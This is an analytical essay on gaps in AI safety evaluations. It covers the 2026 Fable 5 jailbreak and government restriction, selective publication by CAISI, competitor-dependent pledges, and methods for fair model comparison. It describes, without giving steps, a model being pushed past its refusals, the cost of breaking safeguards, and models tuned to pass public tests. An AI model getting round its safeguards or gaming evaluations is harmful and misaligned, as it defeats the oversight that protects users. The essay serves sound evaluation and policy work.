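Qwen is ahead of Gemini and DeepSeek in the Index's averages but behind both on the tests they share. To stay ahead of Gemini on average across all six tests, Qwen would have needed a score below 64.5 on the test it is missing, where the other two Chinese models scored 75.8 and 90.9. Qwen did very well on HELM Safety, so the reviewers had other grounds for praising it, but its average in this collection overstates its safety.

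Google has the opposite problem on HELM Safety, where higher is better. Gemini scored zero on BBQ, a test of social bias that counts only answers in exactly the right form. Its listed average of 0.87 matches the average of its other four scores. Including the zero would lower the average to 0.70 and put Gemini behind DeepSeek. Leaving out the zero was probably right, since a zero from a capable model suggests a formatting fault, like the one that gave Claude Haiku zero for truthfulness in *TriEval*. But the sheet doesn't explain the omission.

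Some columns also combine several versions of a model. xAI's entries cover Grok 4.1 for risk assessment, Grok 4.2 for privacy and Grok 4.3 for the benchmarks, so the company's grade doesn't describe any single version of Grok. The institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June, six days before Anthropic released Fable 5, and Anthropic's benchmark results come from Claude Opus 4.7.

### Was Fable 5 uniquely dangerous?

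Governments can take a company's product off the market, which is a more serious consequence than the embarrassment the Index can cause. In June 2026, US officials restricted Fable 5 and Mythos 5 while leaving rival models on sale. Whether that made sense depends on what attackers could already do with the rivals. Removing Fable 5 would achieve little if GPT-5.5 could find the same software flaws, but it might prevent a great deal of harm if no other model could.

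One of the two parts of the government's case was about capability. An administration official told Axios that other models were not national-security threats because they did not surpass the bar Mythos had set (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026). Any model at that level or above would have to go through the administration first.

The other part was about safeguards and trust. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, wrote that a trusted partner had found a way past the barrier between the consumer model and Mythos's unrestricted cyber abilities. He said Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and that the company had itself lobbied for Mythos to be regulated as a cyberweapon. Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) also cites a report that officials suspected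 a China-linked group of gaining access to Mythos. Anthropic replied that the White House hadn't raised this suspicion in their talks about the jailbreak.

The Amazon report that set off the dispute seems to have had a serious coverage gap. Katie Moussouris, a cybersecurity executive to whom Anthropic showed the report, described a test of three models, all made by Anthropic: Fable 5, Mythos and Claude Opus. The researchers gave them open-source code with known flaws. Fable 5 refused at first but helped after a multi-step manual process, according to CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat*. Such a test can reveal a hole in Fable 5's safeguards, but it can't show that the model offers attackers anything they couldn't get from OpenAI.

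Anthropic later ran the missing comparison and found that Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could identify the same flaws. In one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, and all eight other models Anthropic tried could do the same, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5. A single comparable rival is enough to refute a claim of uniqueness, so it doesn't matter much that Anthropic tested no Gemini, Grok or DeepSeek model. Anthropic had an obvious interest in the result, but anyone with the report could check it by repeating the test on GPT-5.5.

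Dozens of security experts made a similar argument in an open letter to the government. SC Media, a cybersecurity news site, reported that former Facebook security chief Alex Stamos led the group. The signatories called Mythos-class models "quite good" but "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws. They also argued that the jailbreak had only unlocked secure code review, which defenders do every day. CyberScoop noted that the restrictions did not cover OpenAI's Daybreak, which offers similar help with finding and patching flaws.

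These replies address the jailbreak better than they address the model. A test that even Haiku can pass is too easy to show how much stronger Mythos 5 is. Anthropic itself ranks Mythos 5 above every rival at hacking. It argues that Fable 5's safeguards block users from those abilities, and that the reported technique got past only the outer margin of those safeguards. But officials had reason to worry that someone who could get past the margin might get further.

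Harder tests existed, but they covered an earlier version of Mythos. UK AISI tested several models on expert-level cyber tasks, and Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* lists their average pass rates.

| Model | Expert-level cyber tasks passed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 71.4% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 68.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 52.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 48.6% |

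GPT-5.5 also completed the institute's simulated network attack in two of ten attempts. Only Mythos Preview had completed it before. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, the network had no active defenses. In February, UK AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every 4.7 months. It later found that both models substantially exceeded that trend.

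The "bar" in the official's statement to Axios could have meant either Mythos Preview or Mythos 5. GPT-5.5, which OpenAI was selling to the public, had roughly matched Mythos Preview on the British tests. CAISI's later comparisons of the two were mixed. Mythos 5 was released that same week, and there was no public comparison between it and GPT-5.5 on hard tasks. The government may have had classified results that settled the matter, but it published none.

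The coverage gap made misplaced blame more likely, and there is fairly strong evidence that this happened with the jailbreak. Officials restricted one company's product after a report of behavior that rival models could reproduce. The evidence doesn't show that Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were at least as safe as their rivals overall, or that hostility to Anthropic drove the decision, as some critics suspected. Just Security noted that it was unclear why Anthropic was singled out, and Sacks denied any link to the company's earlier disputes with the government.

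Later events partly support the government. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76*, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 models to a small group of trusted partners on 26 June at the government's request, reportedly because of similar cybersecurity concerns. Officials were therefore prepared to restrict another company's strongest model. But they asked OpenAI to delay a launch, whereas they forced Anthropic to withdraw a product people were already using, and GPT-5.5 stayed on sale throughout.

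### Acting before the comparison exists

Officials can reply that they have to act on partial evidence. Amazon called the administration on a Thursday night, and Fable 5 was offline by about 10 p.m. on Friday. If Fable 5's safeguards were failing, spending a week testing rival models could have given attackers time to break into hospitals or banks. Unlike a major cyberattack, a pause can be reversed, and this one was lifted after 18 days.

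This is a good argument for pausing Fable 5, but a weaker one for making no comparison with other models, because a basic comparison took only hours. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, issued that same Friday, already named GPT-5.5 as a model with the same level of capability. The government couldn't just take Anthropic's word for this, but its own testers could have run the same code through GPT-5.5 over the weekend.

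Urgency also doesn't justify reassuring people about the other models. An official who has evidence about one product can restrict it and admit that nobody has checked the rest. An official who tells reporters that the rest aren't threats needs separate evidence for that claim. If the jailbreak was dangerous, the rivals that could produce the same results were dangerous too, and the government's statement gave false reassurance about them.

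Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat who accepts that some models may need export restrictions, objected mainly to the lack of clear rules and consistent standards. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reports that the administration has since completed a framework for evaluating advanced models but plans to show the details only to participating companies. Outsiders won't be able to check which models the government compares.

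### Whose results the US government publishes

Since mid-2025, CAISI has published named evaluations of Chinese models much more often than of American ones. Its main subjects have been three DeepSeek models in September 2025, Kimi K2 Thinking later that year, DeepSeek V4 Pro in May 2026, and GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 in July. CAISI's publication list on the website of its parent body, NIST, also has an entry on GLM-5.3, which Z.ai released in August. None of the listed evaluations from this period focuses mainly on an American model.

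These reports name American models, which CAISI uses as the standard for judging Chinese ones. They include GPT-5.5's scores on cyber tests, for example. But the reports focus on weaknesses in the Chinese model. In the Kimi K3 assessment, UK AISI and CAISI switched off the safeguards of the closed American models to measure the models' full ability. The assessment reported that Kimi K3's safeguards hadn't stopped it from attempting cyberattacks, but it therefore had no matching result for the American models' safeguards.

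The imbalance has ordinary causes. President Trump's AI Action Plan directs CAISI to study Chinese frontier models for censorship and Communist Party talking points, and to publish evaluations as appropriate. Anyone can download an open-weight Chinese model and test it without permission. CAISI tests American models, often before release, under agreements with their developers. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported new agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, and renegotiated ones with Anthropic and OpenAI.

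Those agreements give the government access it might not get otherwise, possibly in exchange for secrecy. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that pre-release test results fall under a nondisclosure agreement or need OpenAI's approval to publish. It added that some evaluators, including CAISI and UK AISI for some of their testing, prefer to keep their full findings private.

Publication is possible, though. NIST's list includes an older joint test that CAISI, then called the US AI Safety Institute, ran with its British counterpart on a model before its release. The British institute has also published cyber results for GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview, so some of the best public government evidence on American models comes from Britain.

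The imbalance may have grown in June 2026. Officials told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while the administration carried out a new executive order, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which cites The Wall Street Journal. In a letter, the Office of Senator Budd (2026) asked the White House to let CAISI publish its research. The assessments of GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 came out the month after the pause was ordered, so it either ended quickly or didn't cover Chinese models. In May, the Commerce Department had removed a description of the agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI from its website, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*.

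CAISI has also stopped publishing some results on Chinese models. Its report on Kimi K2 Thinking included a score for how closely several models followed Communist Party positions. In a letter to the Commerce Secretary, Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, complained that the latest evaluations no longer include such findings. A reader who compares the 2025 and 2026 reports might conclude that Chinese models no longer have this problem, when CAISI has only stopped reporting on it. CAISI has since been renamed CAISSI, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*.

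China has a similar imbalance. CAICT, a Chinese government research institute, tested 15 models from three Chinese companies in 2025 and has found serious safety risks, but it left the names out of most of its results, according to the newsletter ChinAI. A collection of every published government finding would therefore include many named failures of Chinese models reported by the United States and mostly anonymous failures reported by China. Counting them by company would make Chinese models look worse even if American and Chinese models failed equally often.

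### From one country's models to bans and purchases

The first state bans on DeepSeek came months before CAISI first evaluated it, so the bans can't have relied on CAISI's tests. The governors' worries about data and surveillance also don't depend on how often the model refuses harmful requests.

A ban based on the safety results would be more vulnerable to error. A legislator could easily attribute DeepSeek's poor jailbreak results to its country of origin, when part of the cause may be that people can run open-weight models without a company's filters. An agency that replaced DeepSeek with an American open-weight model for this reason could keep the weakness while believing it had removed it.

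Chinese models also differ from one another. CAISI found Z.ai's GLM-5.2 potentially more resistant to jailbreaks and agent hijacking than the other Chinese open-weight models it had evaluated. DeepSeek's results are therefore a poor guide to Z.ai's, and a law that used the DeepSeek tests to justify covering all Chinese models would go beyond the evidence.

Purchasing is a more direct route from CAISI's tests to government decisions. The center has an agreement with the General Services Administration, which handles much of the federal government's buying, to support evaluation of models for USAi. This platform gives agencies access to AI. Federal buyers may see results that the public doesn't. A school district or hospital has only the published reports, which mostly cover models it probably won't buy and contain little about how the safeguards of GPT, Claude and Gemini compare. It may take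 the lack of published failures for these three as a good sign. It is unknown whether any buyer has chosen a worse product for that reason, and finding out would require the unpublished results.

The clearest case of overreach is a claim that one country leads in AI. When CAISI published its first DeepSeek evaluation, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said, "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind." The evaluation compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks, according to BABL AI's *U.S. Evaluation Finds China’s DeepSeek AI Models Lagging, Risky* (2025). The results support his claim about DeepSeek, but supporting the claim that American AI dominates would require testing the best models from other Chinese developers and from other countries.

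A later CAISI report shows how much the choice of Chinese company can matter. On CVE-Bench, Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking trailed GPT-5 by about half as much as DeepSeek V3.1 did. On one mathematics test, Kimi scored 93.1%, slightly above GPT-5's 91.8%.

That doesn't prove Lutnick wrong, since Kimi K2 Thinking came out after he spoke. He was probably right that American models were ahead, because even DeepSeek estimated in 2026 that its V4 was several months behind the frontier. But the 2025 tests couldn't establish how large the lead was over China as a whole. Officials can't cite urgency as an excuse here either. They may have to issue a restriction within a day, but they can delay a press statement or limit it to DeepSeek.

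### Rules that judge one model against others

Some safety rules include comparisons between models. The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the EU's AI Act, lets developers do less testing in some cases if a new model is at least as safe as a suitable reference model. This is sensible. A company that releases a slightly smaller version of a model it has already examined thoroughly would learn little from repeating every expensive test.

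A safety comparison between two models is limited by which tests were run on both. For example, a developer that compared GPT-5 with GPT-4o on jailbreaks alone would judge GPT-5 safer and might skip the privacy tests, on which GPT-5 did worse.

The choice of reference model also matters over time. If a company could compare each new model with the previous one and ignore drops of up to two points, five releases could lower the safety score by ten points without any of them failing. Comparing every release with the same fully tested model prevents this drift. Outsiders can't easily tell whether any developer has relied on a weak comparison under the Code, because companies send their safety reports to the EU's AI Office and don't have to publish them in full.

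After the Fable 5 dispute, Anthropic proposed a relative standard that would score each jailbreak on four criteria. The first, "capability gain", is how far the technique takes a user beyond what existing tools offer. The other three are how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort those attacks take and how easily people can find the technique. Anthropic is drafting the framework with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners.

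Capability gain is the right measure for many decisions, including the one about Fable 5, but the result depends on which other models the assessor checks. The assessor will overestimate a jailbreak's severity if they overlook a strong rival, and underestimate it if they count a model that only a few approved organizations can use.

The score will also fall as other companies release stronger models, even if nobody fixes the flaw. Each release that regulators allow makes the next one look less exceptional. Anthropic reasoned this way in its June statement when it described Fable 5's risks as "comparable to the risks of existing models already deployed across the industry". That is a reasonable objection to singling out Fable 5, but it doesn't show that Fable 5 was safe, because the existing models might be too dangerous to sell.

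### Pledges that depend on competitors

Several companies promised to pause development unilaterally if their models came close to certain dangers. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have weakened or dropped these pledges, in some cases by making them depend on what competitors do. Anthropic replaced its promise with a commitment to consider a pause under such conditions, and OpenAI's framework lets it adjust its requirements in response to competitors' behavior.

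A serious argument for conditional pledges is that if the most careful company stops alone, the others will carry on and the most capable model will end up in less careful hands. The Index's reviewers worried instead that each company would cite the others until none kept to a strict standard.

A pledge of this kind requires a company to judge its rivals, often with very little information. It also reverses the usual advantage of wide coverage. Suppose a company may relax its safeguards if at least one competitor releases a similar model without comparable protection, and each competitor independently has a 20% chance of doing so.

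| Competitors that count | Chance that at least one lacks comparable safeguards |
|---|---|
| 2 | 36% |
| 5 | 67% |
| 8 | 83% |

The more companies the pledge counts as competitors, the easier it is to escape. So a pledge, like a benchmark, needs an inclusion rule that states which rivals count, how capable their models must be, and what evidence of poor safeguards is enough.

Missing evidence makes the problem worse. Of the nine companies in the Index, Alibaba, DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai have published no safety framework. A company looking for a reason to relax its standards could point to any of them. But a company without a published framework may still have safeguards. Alibaba has separate safety teams for its Qwen models and for security, and Chinese law imposes duties on all three Chinese developers. A company that assumed the worst about them would be blaming them unfairly and would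 also lower its own protections.

The Index shows that companies have weakened their pledges, which is an important change, but not that any of them has released a dangerous model because it misjudged a competitor. Such a case would be hard to detect from outside, since a company has little reason to publish its estimate of how safe its rivals are.

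## What evaluators and governments can do about missing models

Evaluators will never test every model, but they can state which ones they meant to cover and why some are missing. This takes little effort and helps readers judge whether a gap matters. Restricted models are harder to include because testing them requires money, permission or a change in the rules.

### The CHART checklist

Medical researchers already have a checklist for studies that test chatbots. Huo, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Reporting guideline for Chatbot Health Advice studies*, set out the Chatbot Assessment Reporting Tool (CHART), with 12 items divided into 39 subitems. They first reviewed 137 studies and found that fewer than 40% reported key details such as the date of the search. An advisory group of 531 people then rated possible items, and a panel of 48 agreed on the final list.

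CHART is thorough about identifying the models in a study.

| Subitem | What researchers should report |
|---|---|
| 3a | The name and version of each model and chatbot, and its date of release or last update |
| 3b | Whether each is open-source or closed |
| 6a | How they reached the model, such as a website or API |
| 6b | The day, month, year, city and country of the queries |
| 12d | The study protocol |

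A companion paper, *Reporting guidelines for chatbot health advice studies* (2025), explains that researchers should give a dated identifier such as "gpt-4o-2024-08-06" because a model can change under the same name. They should also give the location because some models aren't available everywhere.

CHART is much looser about the choice of models. Researchers have to explain why they are evaluating the chatbots (2a) and name any comparators (2b). No subitem requires them to state an inclusion rule or list the eligible chatbots they left out. CHART's standard diagram starts with the number of chatbots tested and has no box for those considered and rejected. Huo and colleagues did give such figures for their own review, which screened 7,752 articles to find the 137.

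A study can therefore follow CHART without making clear which models it considered and left out. In *Safety, accuracy, empathy, reliability, and readability of large language model chatbot responses*, Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested five chatbots' advice on vegetarian and vegan diets. They recorded the modes they used, the city (Chongqing) and the dates (20 to 27 May 2026). They "purposively selected" ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, DeepSeek and Doubao to cover different developers, and described other systems as outside the study's scope. Readers can't tell whether the team considered Claude or Grok. The version records are also incomplete, because the companies didn't always disclose exactly which model had answered.

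Blasingame, Koonce and colleagues (2025) also followed CHART in *Comparing Five Generative AI Chatbots’ Answers to LLM-Generated Clinical Questions*, but changed their panel partway through. They chose ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot in October 2024, then added DeepSeek and Grok-3 in early 2025 because the new releases had attracted so much public interest. The first three chatbots had already written the study's 45 questions, so DeepSeek and Grok-3 answered only questions written by the other three. The team disclosed this and found no significant difference among the five, so the change probably did little harm, but public interest is too vague a criterion for deciding which models to include.

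CHART's protocol item should discourage such changes, but researchers can mark it as not applicable. The completed checklist in *Appendix A. CHART Checklist and Methodological Diagram*, which appears to belong to the same study, marks it that way.

### Fixing the panel before testing

An inclusion rule works best if outsiders can apply it and get the same list. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) gives a good example. The researchers used download counts from 15 October 2025 on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, to find the ten most downloaded organizations that had released foundation models that year, then chose the most downloaded model from each. Downloads are a poor guide to how much a model is used, and taking one model per organization can leave out a popular second one. But readers can see both weaknesses because the rule is explicit.

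The next step is to list every model that met the rule but went untested, with the reason and the date. The reason helps readers guess which way the gap distorts the result. OpenAI's o3-pro was missing from the joint test with Anthropic because of an incompatible interface, so readers can infer little about its safety from its absence. Fable 5 was unavailable in June because of a reported safety failure, which is much more worrying. If a team writes "not available" for both, readers can't tell the two cases apart.

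This list takes up perhaps a page of an appendix. Researchers can make it misleading by defining eligibility so narrowly that no models appear to be missing. Basing eligibility on an outside measure of how widely models are used makes that harder, and also puts locally banned apps, such as DeepSeek's, back on the list.

Important models will still come out after the team has fixed its panel. The protocol can allow additions up to a stated date, as long as nobody on the team has seen any results. After that, a new model belongs in a separate table.

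CHART could adopt these steps. Its organizers planned to review it regularly until the end of 2026, and any change needs the agreement of at least 13 of the 14 panel members. Huo and colleagues note that reporting improved after earlier medical guidelines came out. But CHART covers only health advice, so safety evaluators would need their own version.

### Empty cells and the removal check

Evaluators should leave a table cell empty when a result is missing and put any estimate in a separate column. They should compare averages only over tests that have results for every model, and can add worst-case bounds for the other tests.

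If scores depend on the panel, evaluators can remove each model in turn and recalculate the ranking. The earlier example of rank reversal, with four invented models A to D, shows how this works. On both tests of refusing harmful requests, the order from best to worst was A, B, C, D. On the test of answering harmless requests, it was B, C, D, A. The table gives each model's mean win rate.

| Removed | A | B | C | D | First place |
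|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.67 | 0.78 | 0.44 | 0.11 | B |
| A | – | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.00 | B |
| B | 0.67 | – | 0.67 | 0.17 | A and C tie |
| C | 0.67 | 0.67 | – | 0.17 | A and B tie |
| D | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.17 | – | A and B tie |
| C and D | 0.67 | 0.33 | – | – | A |

In the row without C, for example, B beats one of its two rivals on each of the two refusal tests and both rivals on the third test, so its mean is (0.5 + 0.5 + 1) ÷ 3 = 0.67.

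Removing C or D alone turns B's lead over A into a tie, and removing both puts A ahead. If C and D are smaller versions of B, an evaluator who removes only one model at a time will miss the full reversal. The evaluator should therefore also remove each company's models as a group. *When Metrics Disagree* (2026) found that, among models that predict missing facts in databases, removing a whole family consistently changed the results more than removing one model.

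The calculation needs no new tests and takes a computer seconds. If the leader changes, the evaluator should report that the data don't determine which is first. Evaluators who rank by average pass rate can skip the calculation.

Evaluators can run the same check on tests. In *BenchScope* (2026), removing one of six tests dropped a large leaderboard's top model to fourth. Only about 3% of pairs of models changed order, so close overall agreement between two rankings doesn't guarantee that they have the same top model.

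Some rankings change little when models are removed. *Benchmark Health Index* (2026), which ranks benchmarks rather than models, removed up to 60% of the models at random, and the correlation with the original ranking stayed above 0.92. Random removal is an easy test because models usually go missing for a reason. A ranking that passes it may still change when all the Chinese models or all the models from secretive companies are left out. Removing models also can't show how a model that nobody has tested would affect the ranking.

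### Rank intervals

A rank interval gives the best and worst places that a model could plausibly hold. The evaluator tests each pair of models for a difference too large to be chance, then counts:

best possible rank = 1 + number of models significantly better

worst possible rank = number of models tested − number significantly worse

Ten models make 45 pairs, and a few of those will differ by chance, so an evaluator comparing all of them needs stronger evidence for each difference than when comparing a single pair.

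In CCDH's *Killer Apps*, Claude refused in 49 of 72 answers and Snapchat's My AI in 39. Claude's lead is 14 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 16 points if the answers are independent, so the interval for Claude's rank includes both first and second place.

The rank interval covers only the tested models, but evaluators can extend it by adding one place to the worst possible rank for each missing model, since any of them might have beaten all the tested ones. With two models missing, "first or second of ten" becomes "first to fourth of twelve."

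An interval's width also depends on what the evaluator wants to generalize about. In *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks*, Neuhof and Benjamini (2026) compared 15 models on 57 subjects. Each model had a single clear rank when they counted every answer as a separate observation. But when they treated the subjects as a sample from a larger set of possible subjects, the intervals overlapped, and three models could each have been fourth. Someone comparing models on safety before buying one usually needs the second kind of interval, because users will ask about things that weren't in the test.

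Safety comparisons often include too few tests to give a strong guarantee about how a model will rank on a new one. In *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards*, Neuhof and Benjamini (2026) give a method for predicting a model's rank on a new test of the same general kind. With only three tests, the guaranteed chance of a correct prediction is below 50%. Reaching 90% takes about 40 tests, if the evaluator allows a 5% error rate within each test. The paper also warns against the bootstrap, a common shortcut that estimates uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the results. In simulations with tied models, bootstrap intervals contained the true ranks only 66% of the time, compared with 98% for a method that compares models in pairs.

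Someone choosing a shortlist may not need exact ranks. For a top-five shortlist, the method in *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) includes a model only if its worst possible rank is fifth or better.

### Getting access to restricted models

A research exemption lets approved staff test a banned app on a separate device, with a new account and no university data. The 2022 law banning TikTok on federal devices requires exceptions for security researchers, and agencies must document how they will limit the risk. UT Austin and the University at Buffalo state no such exemption for DeepSeek. To offer one, a university would need little more than a spare phone and someone to approve requests. It is hard to tell how much research these exemptions have made possible, because papers don't have to mention using one.

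Exemptions don't help when the model is secret or dangerous. In those cases, a government or university can set up a secure testing site where approved researchers run tests on isolated computers. This is expensive, and testing a closed model still requires its developer's cooperation. The working examples described so far come from governments, such as the classified tests of Claude with US nuclear officials and the simulated networks that UK AISI uses for cyber tests.

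Governments have published some comparisons. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* puts DeepSeek V4 Pro's cyber capability about level with that of Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released five months earlier. In 2025, the institute's internal tests had put open-weight models six to ten months behind. Readers can compare the UK estimate with CAISI's, although the two used different tests.

Another remedy is to guarantee access for outside evaluators. Companies that sign the European Union's Code of Practice agree to have qualified outside evaluators assess their models for systemic risk. They must give these evaluators enough access, information, time and computing power. Companies can skip the outside assessment if a model is already proven comparably safe or if they can't find evaluators after reasonable efforts.

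In late 2025 the Future of Life Institute compared these duties with what eight companies had reported.

| Company | Outside evaluators | Longest continuous access before release |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | UK AISI and Apollo Research, among others | Not given |
| OpenAI | Nine named organizations | Two to three weeks |
| Google DeepMind | Not named | Three to five weeks |
| xAI | Not named | More than five weeks |
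| Z.ai | CAICT, a Chinese government institute | Not given |
| Meta, DeepSeek, Alibaba | None mentioned | None mentioned |

Five of the eight companies reported outside testing, so the practice is fairly common among leading developers. But it doesn't produce comparative evaluations, because each company chooses its own testers and terms. For a comparison, the same testers would need similar access to several companies' models and permission to publish all the results together. Companies can also stop giving voluntary access. Z.ai reported outside tests in this survey, but none before release in the institute's summer 2026 survey. Researchers who work without a company's invitation also need legal protection.

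Countries can also share testing. If a Canadian partner runs the DeepSeek tests for a Texas university, both should also test one model available to them both. If that model fails 20% of the time in Texas and 26% in Canada, differences in setup or location may be affecting the results, and the partners shouldn't interpret a similar gap between DeepSeek and ChatGPT as a difference in safety.

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a government network, has begun to work on common methods. Its *International Joint Testing Exercise* (2026) tested AI agents for leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity threats. It lists participants from Singapore, Japan, Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Kenya, South Korea and the United Kingdom, but none from the United States or China, where most leading developers are based. UK AISI and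 CAISI have gone further by publishing joint results on Kimi K3. But even close partners can lose access, as British testers did under the US directive on Fable 5.

### Leaderboards that add new models

Some evaluators maintain leaderboards instead of running one-time studies. On 29 July 2026 the nonprofit FAR.AI launched one for safeguards, described in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). The leaderboard estimates how much an attacker would have to spend to find a reusable way past a model's protections against chemical, biological or cyber misuse.

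| Model | Estimated cost |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | More than $14,000 (none found) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | More than $14,000 (none found) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Under $300 |
| Grok 4.5 | $58 across all areas, $24 for cyber misuse alone |

The figures apply to a low-effort attacker using FAR.AI's own tools. An expert might do better, and the two strongest models may have weaknesses that the tests didn't cover.

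FAR.AI argues that safety depends on the weakest model an attacker can reach. The launch panel had four hosted American models and no open-weight or Chinese ones, so it may not have included the weakest. Adding models can only lower the minimum cost of a successful attack or leave it unchanged. The finding that an attacker could succeed for $24 therefore holds regardless of which models were left out, but attackers may not need to spend that much.

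FAR.AI says it will add new models as companies release them and raise its standard as attacks change. A model tested against July's attacks may then look stronger than one tested against tougher attacks in December. FAR.AI can retest older models while they remain available, or label each result with the test version.

*M-GATE* (2026), a language benchmark, has clear rules for which models it includes and keeps. It accepts general-purpose text models that its team can reach through an API, never deletes a score, and labels models whose APIs have closed. By default it shows models released in the past 12 months and keeps older ones behind a filter. Google's Android team keeps a dated public log for its coding benchmark. Android Developers' *Changelog* (2026) records that on 8 July the team added Claude Fable 5 and archived Claude Opus 4.6, among others. The entries don't give reasons, though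 adding them would take only a few words.

A promise to test each new release still leaves gaps. The security company Gray Swan makes this promise for its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which had reports on 78 models in November 2026. The tracker's tests of chemical and biological safeguards covered 54 models each, and its test of cheating by AI agents covered 20. Google's Gemini 4 Neon had results for eight of the tracker's 17 benchmarks. That is impressive coverage for such recent models, but readers should check how many models each test covers instead of relying on the total.

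### Breadth, misuse and tuning

The most practical objection to wider panels is that they leave fewer attempts for each model. Suppose a team can run 1,200 attempts in total. With four models, each gets 300 attempts, and a measured failure rate of 20% has a margin of error of about five points. With 12 models, each gets 100, and the margin grows to about eight points. But if the eight added models account for a quarter of all use, the loss of precision is well worth it, because including them narrows the worst-case range for the overall failure rate by 25 points.

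The objection is much stronger for rare failures. If a model gives a catastrophic answer once in 500 attempts, 300 attempts have a 45% chance of finding it and 100 have only an 18% chance. A team looking for such failures may do better to test a few models thoroughly. It can also combine the two approaches by first giving all 12 models 50 attempts each, then using the other 600 on the three that seem most important. The first round could still miss a model with rare but severe failures.

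Another objection is that a published ranking tells attackers which model to use. This risk is real, and withholding the details of successful attacks doesn't remove it. But testing costs $24 or $58, so a serious attacker can find the weak models without help, while a school or hospital can't easily run such tests. The better policy is to name the models after giving their developers a set period to fix the problem, and to keep the details of the attacks private.

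That policy requires a reliable way to contact developers. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) argue that researchers don't have one and that AI needs a disclosure system like the one in cybersecurity. Gleave runs FAR.AI, so he knows the problem first-hand but also has a stake in how people judge such work. A company could use a waiting period to delay bad news, so the deadline should be set in advance.

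Developers may also tune their models to the tests, which is sometimes what evaluators want. FAR.AI published a minimum standard based on defenses that some companies already use, and adopting those defenses makes a model safer. But training a model to refuse only the exact test questions improves its score without making users much safer. Evaluators can detect this by keeping a second, similar set of questions private. If a model refuses 95% of the public questions and 70% of the private ones, it has probably learned the public test.

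Gray Swan keeps its test questions private, and FAR.AI held back some attacks. Secrecy makes it harder for outsiders to check whether a test is fair. It also may not last, because a company that hosts a model can see the questions evaluators send. Under the EU's Code, companies agree not to store or analyze outside evaluators' test data without permission. For outside tests, Anthropic uses settings that prevent storage, and OpenAI offers them on request where technically feasible. Evaluators without such an agreement should replace some questions in each round and keep enough old ones to tell whether a change in the score comes from the model or the test.
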